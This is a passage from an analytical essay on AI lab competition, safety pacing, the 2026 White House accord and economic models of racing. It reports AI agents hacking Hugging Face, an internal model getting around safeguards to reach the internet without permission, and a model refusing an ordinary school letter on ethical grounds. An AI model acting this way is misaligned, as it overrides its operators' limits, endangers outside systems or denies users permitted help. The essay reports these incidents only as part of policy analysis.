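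Users notice and dislike these faults, so customer pressure to fix them should be at its strongest. That pressure may have persuaded Meta to wait, but it didn't get the faults fixed before launch. Most users presumably installed Muse before the reports came out, so the downloads don't prove that they are indifferent. They may yet leave, and Meta may repair the product to keep them. Zuckerberg's August essay makes a stronger claim, that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But ten million downloads of an agent with these faults suggest that people will adopt a product before it deserves their trust.

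Do businesses choose more carefully? The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from investors in the labs:

- In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, 46% of organizations named security and safety as a reason for switching models, as Willison (2024) records. Price came next at 44%, then performance at 42%. A company worried about leaks of its own data would have chosen the first answer too.
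- The technology site VentureBeat credits Anthropic's lead in business spending, which it puts at 40% to OpenAI's 27%, to Claude being more predictable. Its example is an executive who prefers Claude's writing.
- In a survey of about 500 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, the share using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in a year. The researchers attribute much of the rise to coding assistants, according to SaaStr, a site about the software business.
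- The venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 technology executives at large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z invests in OpenAI.

The figures in VentureBeat come from a December 2025 report by Menlo, which invests in Anthropic. Menlo and a16z each put the company it invests in ahead in spending. The figures do support the claim that businesses pay for models that work reliably and keep their data secure. None of them shows a business choosing a lab because its models are less likely to help a stranger attack a hospital.

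One would expect that gap, because customer demand pushes developers to fix a fault only if buyers notice it, suffer from it, and can switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 million tasks. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1% chance of encountering the mistake that year, so it has little reason to pay for a safer model. But if all customers together run 100 million tasks a day, the mistake happens about once a day. Even the customer whose task goes wrong may not mind much if the victim is an outsider.

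Customer demand can also encourage labs to weaken protections for the public. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a school's letter to parents because it objected to standardized tests on ethical grounds. Most people would find that refusal silly. But customers also dislike refusals that protect other people, and a criminal will value an agent that does exactly as he asks.

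### Whether rivals keep one another in check

In his essay, Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer than it is now. He argues similarly that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems. He notes that Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked, relied on widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities.

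The argument depends on defense keeping up with attack. In software it may well, because a company can use the same tool as the attacker to find a hole, then send out a repair within hours. Biology is harder, because even someone with a superintelligent biologist can't send out a vaccine overnight. Zuckerberg accepts that this risk has few precedents, and proposes controlling dangerous physical materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge, but in a pandemic even the first example could do great harm.

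Rivals might also protect the public by exposing one another's faults. A lab can test a competitor's released model and has a motive to publish bad results. But it can't inspect a model the competitor is still developing, and some of the most worrying incidents happen during development. OpenAI itself was slow to discover the Hugging Face breach, so its rivals had little chance of warning anyone. Meta's employees and a news agency revealed the problems with Muse without a competitor's help.

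Labs may also choose not to criticize one another. At Dreamforce, Amodei said that it was "very tempting to attack your competitor" after a safety incident, but more responsible for a lab to examine its own record. That is sensible if the aim is to learn from accidents, but people who distrust private cooperation have some reason to worry about an industry whose members are reluctant to criticize one another.

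The fear of concentrated power is a better objection to some forms of slowdown than to others. If the leading labs privately agree how fast to go, they could use the agreement to protect their own positions, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. A law that makes every lab test for eight weeks doesn't put the labs under common control, but it should be written carefully because it could reduce their number if small companies can't afford to comply. Zuckerberg supports oversight as well as rivalry. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and check each release against them, and he thinks an industry-wide version would help.

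His argument is most strained on recursive self-improvement. He writes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. A system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could then outweigh all the others combined and become the single superintelligence he fears. He hopes that several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time, and wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But he also says that any lab which holds back from self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", which is very close to the critics' account of why labs race. On his view, the public is safe only if the labs stay close together, but this also gives each lab the strongest reason to hurry.

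Even a stable balance might not be peaceful. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column replying to Zuckerberg, compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series where one family's near-monopoly on them ends and the family splits into two sides, each with dragons. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The comparison illustrates that rivals with powerful weapons may use them and harm everyone else. Monopoly is obviously dangerous too, so the comparison doesn't settle which arrangement is worse.

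### What a delay costs

Zuckerberg expects AI to bring cures "much sooner", and argues that the long-term answer to risks from scientific discovery is faster science. Almost everyone in the dispute, including Amodei, accepts that a delay could therefore lead to deaths. They disagree about how much harm a delay would do and what benefits it would bring.

Suppose that faster AI would save a million lives a year, so a three-month delay would lead to 250,000 deaths, and that the delay would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. These numbers are invented too, and a higher estimate of the medical benefits would raise that threshold.

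The answer therefore depends largely on how likely someone thinks the catastrophe is. Huang told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, although weeks earlier he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). If the risk is zero, no delay is worthwhile. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%. On that figure, a three-month delay would need to remove only a fortieth of the risk to be worthwhile. Huang called Hinton's estimate irresponsible and unscientific, and pointed to Hinton's mistaken advice to stop training radiologists. That mistake is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's estimate, but it does little to justify an estimate of zero.

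How much harm a delay does also depends on whether medical progress needs new frontier models. Amodei said at Dreamforce that companies are now using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value they could get from AI even if it stopped improving. His figure is a guess, and it probably fits office work better than drug discovery, but people would keep finding uses for existing models during a slowdown. Clinical trials and regulatory approval also take time. Zuckerberg himself asks the Food and Drug Administration to speed up its procedures to keep pace with AI. Where approval is the slowest step, three months lost at a frontier lab may delay a treatment by much less than three months.

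A slowdown could also leave much scientific AI alone. Zuckerberg cites the biological models that Biohub, the research organization he started with Priscilla Chan, has released for work on cells and proteins. A rule on the most capable general models need not cover specialized tools like these. A ban as broad as the one Sanders and Casar propose would be harder to defend this way, since it would give up the benefits permanently.

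### Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to China

Zuckerberg also argues against delay by pointing to foreign labs, which no US rule can reach. He describes AI as "likely the most competitive industry in history", in which rivals copy new ideas within months. He thinks even a two-month lead is very valuable, and that a policy delaying American releases by one month could put that lead at risk. He also says China can build energy capacity and other physical infrastructure faster than the US.

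The best openly released models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* cites an earlier Menlo report that put open models in general nine to twelve months behind closed ones. It is reasonable to worry about losing such a short lead, because an American lab that is four months ahead can't stop work for six months and stay in front if the Chinese labs carry on at the same speed.

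If American labs delayed their releases, Chinese labs might also slow down. A lab that follows can learn from the leader, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but it can't distill a model that nobody outside the leading lab can use. If a Chinese lab advanced only by copying released models, a one-month delay in American releases would slow both sides by a month and leave the gap unchanged. If it advanced entirely by its own work, the gap would shrink by a month. Chinese labs presumably do some of both, so a one-month delay should shrink the American lead by less than a month.

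It also matters whether the American lab delays training or release. If it finishes training a model and spends another month testing it before release, it still has the model, and the government can use it to repair important systems. Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the government early versions during training for this purpose. A pause in training gives up more of the lead. But long delays before release raise his other worry, that labs will keep their most powerful models for themselves.

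Export controls on chips offer a way to protect the American lead without hurrying. Zuckerberg says they have slowed foreign labs and wants to continue them, though his essay gives no measure of the effect. If he's right, the controls give the US more time, some of which it could use for safety. He partly accepts this, writing that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions". But he also wants to protect distillation, because American open models need the freedom to learn from other models, and that freedom also helps Chinese labs catch up.

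Those who favor slowing down mostly want other countries to slow down too. Amodei proposes coordination between governments as well as companies, and the bill from Sanders and Casar also aims for international agreements. These proposals answer the China argument only if each side can check whether the other is complying, and Anthropic has warned that a developer could easily train in secret. Until such checks are possible, a short delay for testing is much easier to defend against that argument than a long pause in training.

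Zuckerberg concludes that falling behind would "almost certainly" be a larger and longer-term threat to national security than any specific problem that arises in developing AI. That's plausible if the problem is a serious hack, but much less so if it's losing control of the system, a danger he takes seriously in the same essay. An American lab gains little from building a model first if it can't control it.

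## The case that labs can change the race themselves

A lab that worries about the race can set an example and hope that its rivals copy it, or it can ask them to slow down together with it. Anthropic began by trying to set an example, and since September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also sought a joint slowdown. Much of the appeal of both approaches is that labs can start on them without waiting for Congress.

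### Leading by example

Amodei sets out the theory of the race to the top in his November essay. A careful lab publishes its safety techniques, and other companies adopt them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei's goal for Anthropic was to make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company.

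He says the most about recruits. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X, and he has them tell this to the companies they turned down. After a few of them do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it and people tend to underestimate it.

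In the invented example of two labs, rushing earned a lab 3 more than testing, whatever its rival did, so this effect would have to be worth more than 3 to make both labs test. Suppose that when one lab tests and the other rushes, researchers worth 4 leave the rushing lab for the careful one. A lab that tests alone now earns 1 + 4 = 5, which beats the 4 it would get if both rushed. A lab that rushes alone earns 8 − 4 = 4, less than the 5 it would get if both tested. So both labs test, and they keep testing after the practice has spread, because the first to drop it would lose researchers.

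The effect depends on the rushing lab losing those people. If the careful lab's new staff come from universities instead, its rival still earns 8 by rushing and 5 by testing, so it keeps rushing. Good AI researchers are scarce and often move between labs, which favors Amodei's account. But recruits can reward only the precautions they can see, such as a published safety framework, and they can't easily tell whether a lab tested its last model for eight weeks or six.

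Amodei's evidence is his experience of hiring thousands of people. He is well placed to know, but he is also defending his company's strategy. When he describes the mechanism, he doesn't identify what was copied or name a company that copied it.

Safety frameworks are the usual example of labs copying each other's practices, and they show how slow the copying can be. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Meta may have been unusually slow, but the slowest lab to adopt a practice matters a great deal, because a criminal looking for help with an attack will choose the least careful lab. A lab can also narrow its framework after rivals have copied it, as Anthropic did.

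Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the leading company, which can do more to improve the others' practices, but a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. (He adds in a footnote that a lab can still have some influence from behind.) By his own standard, the strategy succeeds only if the practices that spread remove more risk than the extra speed adds. This is very hard to check because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Amodei says that the company has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy overall.

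Some of the people he most needs to persuade disagree. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This is a practical problem as well as an embarrassment, because a company that spreads good practice through its recruits will have less influence if people who care about safety stop wanting to work there.

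### Amodei's plan of September 2026

By September Amodei no longer thought that careful work at each lab was enough. He thought labs also had to improve their models more slowly, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he was right about the timing, a safety practice that takes 17 months to reach a major lab would arrive too late.

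He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so he thought studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

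Under his plan, labs would keep training models, and outside evaluators would confirm that the labs were taking enough time to make the models safe. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a giant rocket engine to the back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more precisely, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. To apply that definition, someone must choose the level and a way to measure it, which has turned out to be difficult.

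Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, with employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

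Labs don't have to take the steps in order, but the first makes the second more believable. Embedded evaluators would check whether a lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Each lab would then have more reason to believe that its rivals are really testing.

The evaluators' independence is doubtful. Besides his objections about pay, Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges on METR, the evaluator Amodei names, which is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Gyges says METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. The lack of secure authority is the most serious problem. A lab can hire a second evaluator if the first is short of people, and Anthropic has since brought in two more. But evaluators have a reason to avoid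 offending a lab that can end their access at will, and only a law or a binding contract could remove that power.

### How the other labs responded

According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours. They gave up little by doing so, because Amodei had not yet asked anyone to delay a particular model by a set number of weeks.

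The more substantial cooperation had started weeks earlier with safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that on September 15 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared these talks to safety cooperation among airlines. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

That seems to conflict with Amodei's view that some coordination needs government support, probably because the two men were thinking of different agreements. Airlines tell one another about faults that could bring down a plane without agreeing to fly fewer planes. Labs can likewise warn one another about a dangerous behavior in their models without deciding together how fast to build new ones. The subscribers' lawsuit challenges the kind of agreement that sets speed. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam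 Schiff would create a narrow antitrust exemption for the safer kind of coordination, sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

Lehane, who was in Washington to meet lawmakers, also said that OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, adding, "Whatever we can get through." President Trump had called the fears behind the proposed slowdown a hoax.

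### The White House accord

Two weeks later Trump gathered the companies for an agreement of a different kind. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence themselves, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't refer only to systems beyond human ability.) The text is about a page long, plus signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

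1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
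4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

This is fairly ordinary corporate control, similar to how a large company checks its accounts. It could still be useful, because a safety team that finds a fault just before a profitable launch has somewhere to take its complaint, and directors who have read the report will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But the reports go to the lab's own board, so unless the lab publishes them, its rivals have no more reason than before to believe that it is testing properly. A lab that rushes under the accord also keeps whatever it gains by doing so.

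The accord is encouraging for believers in the race to the top. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on September 12, and its main rivals accepted some form of outside assessment on September 29. That took 17 days, compared with 17 months for Meta's safety framework. Amodei notes that the accord called for similar steps across the industry. But an outside auditor may visit only once a year, which is much less than employee-like access. Anthropic's example was also only one of several pressures. A run of alarming safety failures had put all the labs on the defensive, and the president wanted an agreement.

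Those involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Both positions have some support in the accord, because it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

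### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has announced the most detailed steps. Johnson (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company now has embedded evaluators from METR, the biological risk specialist SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic also announced that it would not start pretraining its next models until January, at least six weeks later than the November start it had planned. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the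 pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

The company has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in that race. If the labs are that close, the company is giving up significant ground by making these decisions.

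Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought. If they were rewarding caution, that is good news for the race to the top, because it gives rival labs a reason to slow down too. But they may have been responding to rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

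OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic, by contrast, describes its own delays as precautionary. On November 29, the day before Amodei announced them, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models. Both companies had signed the accord two months earlier, but Anthropic was experimenting with limits on such self-improvement.

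### From voluntary steps to legislation

Amodei's November essay asks Congress to turn much of this into law. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh gives their main requirements:

1. A lab assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers test the models and can block both internal training and release.
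3. Labs admit embedded evaluators.
4. Labs wait for a set period before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. A lab that crosses a capability threshold can't train or deploy a more powerful model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The largest changes from the accord are the power to block a model and the attention to what happens inside a lab before release. Rules that cover only release would do little about AI that improves AI, since a lab can use a model for research without ever selling it. They also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during an internal exercise.

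The waiting period is new, and Anthropic is trying a version of it. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier in research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training, though safety teams may use it during that time. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a lab produces a new generation every 120 days and can't make progress until its newest model is available. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model, so two weeks is a modest delay. Anthropic also calls its voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

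Amodei considered two methods of pacing. The government could limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, or it could block new models until their safeguards catch up. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives labs an incentive to build safer technology. A cap on computing power would hold back a lab with excellent safeguards for as long as a lab with poor ones. If safeguards determined when a lab could continue, the lab that solved its safety problems first could move ahead first, so labs would still compete but would need good safeguards to win.

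It would also depend heavily on whoever decides that the safeguards are good enough. Amodei suggests a federal body with new legal powers, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. He and the supporters of binding rules therefore agree on a good deal, and the case for labs changing the race themselves is narrower than it was. Labs can try out rules before a legislature adopts them and show that a company can survive them.

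### A limit on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They still want labs to build smarter AI, and they credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But they want limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and these limits would change over time. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

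They suggest defining the limit in terms of perplexity, an idea that comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how poorly, on average, the model predicts the tokens that actually come next. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to those tokens.

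For example, if a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing at each step among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

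Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the measure, and no examiner has to grade the answers. It also tests more than it seems to, because predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program takes some understanding of mathematics or programming. Amodei credited OpenAI for the idea in his essay.

Four days later, his colleague Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more critical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for successful ones.

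For example, a lab that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use reinforcement learning to make it better at long tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. The model's perplexity might hardly change, or even get worse, while the model became more dangerous. Better tools, or a thousand copies of the model working together, would also add capability that perplexity doesn't measure. Perplexity also depends on the text chosen for the test, so a lab might train its model to do slightly worse on the official sample. Keeping the sample secret would help with this last problem but not with the others.

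Perplexity could still serve as one of several measures. The exchange was also useful because labs that intend to agree on a limit must first compare figures, and Anthropic published its figures within days.

The educational technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) makes a more basic objection. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the proposal, he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if labs have to stop until they have proved their safeguards. But if labs can raise a limit by agreement among themselves, the pressure to do so will be greatest when a rival is about to pass it, so it matters a great deal who decides when to raise it.

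### Whether the lab leaders are serving themselves

Critics of both essays suspect that the leaders of the race want to slow it down because they are ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's earlier call for labs to slow down or pause, in June, came days after it had reportedly filed for its share sale. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

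Sacks makes a political version of the charge. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". He expects compulsory testing to create long queues and handicap the US against China. The Fortune columnist replies that San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops more heavily than the federal government regulates OpenAI or Anthropic, and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because losing one of three leading labs would harm the market more than losing a few of those restaurants would harm the city.

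The suspicion has some basis, because a rule that delayed every lab by two months would probably let the leader keep its lead, and the money that comes with it, for longer. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure the labs, but this might not reassure subscribers hoping for a better or cheaper model.

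Amodei answers mainly by pointing to Anthropic's conduct. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it concluded that nobody could build it safely. He had complained in September that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit. His proposed law would also exempt companies well behind the frontier, so it would do little to keep out small start-ups, though it could still burden a rival that is just catching up.

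The delays are better evidence than the statements, because a lab that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. But the delays don't show that Anthropic would accept a large loss. It has postponed one round of training by six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. If he believes the longer wait is necessary for safety, Anthropic most likely chose the shorter one because its rivals don't have to wait at all.

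## How strongly rivalry pushes labs to speed up: models and experiments

Anthropic's choice of a short wait suggests that rivals make a lab hurry, but it doesn't show by how much. Researchers can't observe the same labs developing AI without competitors, so they use mathematical models and, more recently, experiments in which people play a simple racing game for money.

The formal work began with a 2016 paper in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described how the value of arriving first can lead developers to give up safety for speed, which they called a race to the precipice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each developer in this model decides once and for all. In some newer models, labs respond to one another as the race goes on, and another is meant to measure the pressure to speed up.

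### What a racing lab demands before it slows down

That measurement comes from the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which follows three labs through a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. At full speed, with half of the computing power going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

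During those months an AI system may escape control. If that happens at any lab, all three lose their businesses. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

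Delay affects total hazard in two ways. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, which makes every later level less dangerous. But labs also spend longer at each level, exposed to its dangers. In Gan's numbers, when labs are moving at full speed, one more month reduces hazard by 10.8% through extra knowledge and adds 2.6% through extra exposure, for a net reduction of a little over 8%. Gan calls this net figure the value of a month.

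A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the value of the month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where:

- N is the number of labs, here three;
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a lab prefers money now to money a month later, here 0.25%;
- κ (kappa) is how much an early arrival helps a lab win the market, here 0.075 per month, so that a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5;
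- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, here 0.5.

The first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. They add up to 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. If a rule made all three labs wait together, the month would need to remove only 0.25%.

To put the formula in dollars, suppose each surviving lab has a business worth $100 billion whether or not it wins, and the winner gets another $300 billion. (The amounts are invented, but the proportions are Gan's.) Each lab has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it expects $200 billion. Arriving a month earlier than its rivals raises that chance from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expects. Getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%. A month of delay therefore costs the lab 2.75% of its expected $200 billion.

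A lab that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, because it runs only one of the three projects. For the delay to be worthwhile, a third of the value of a month must therefore be at least 2.75%, which puts the hurdle at 8.25%. Under a common rule, no lab loses ground, and one of the three still wins the prize. The labs give up only the 0.25% for getting their money later, and they get the whole reduction in hazard.

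These are percentages of hazard, not percentage points of probability. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a joint delay that removes 8.25% of the hazard lowers that chance to about 73%. The labs would jointly accept a month's delay even to remove 0.25% of the hazard, which lowers the chance by only six hundredths of a percentage point.

### How much faster the labs go

Gan works out how much research the labs would do under different arrangements:

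| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a research share of 0.06% does not quite stop research. By month 69, that share amounts to more than three times the computing power that a racing lab used for research at the start. Few governments would impose a rule like this, and the version with a 12-month limit is closer to what people in the dispute propose. That version removes 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the full rule.

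One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. A lab that cuts its research only to 10% gets a similar share, 30%, of the gain from a common rule at that level. Restraint by one lab therefore helps in this model, contrary to the excuse that nobody is safer when a careful lab holds back, but most of the danger remains.

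When one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the business that each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan's three-lab case lies exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't react to a small change in either direction.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% is an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, and chooses κ to match. At that speed a month of delay is worth 8.3%, while impatience and the shared risk can account for a hurdle of only 0.75%. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest for the prize, but that remainder would also include anything else that makes labs hurry, such as overconfidence or pressure from investors.

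The calculation also assumes that safety research keeps making progress. If researchers learned nothing from an extra month, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the same assumption.

Gan's estimate of how much of the danger comes from the contest, rather than from each lab ignoring part of the risk it creates, depends on which of the two is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the probability under the common rule. If each lab must first count all the hazard its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

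The order in which we remove the two forces matters because they multiply each other, so the 91% is not the share of AI risk that comes from competition. A lab that gains 2.75% from a month of speed and counts only a third of the hazard acts as if the gain were three times as large, which makes its hurdle 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. Removing the contest lowers the hurdle to 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%. If the contest continues but each lab counts its hazard in full, the hurdle is 2.75%. Either change slows the labs a great deal, so a government could achieve a lot by dealing with only one.

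With an input of 25%, rivalry matters less:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hurdle for a racing lab | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| How much of the gap closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| How much closes if the contest goes last | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

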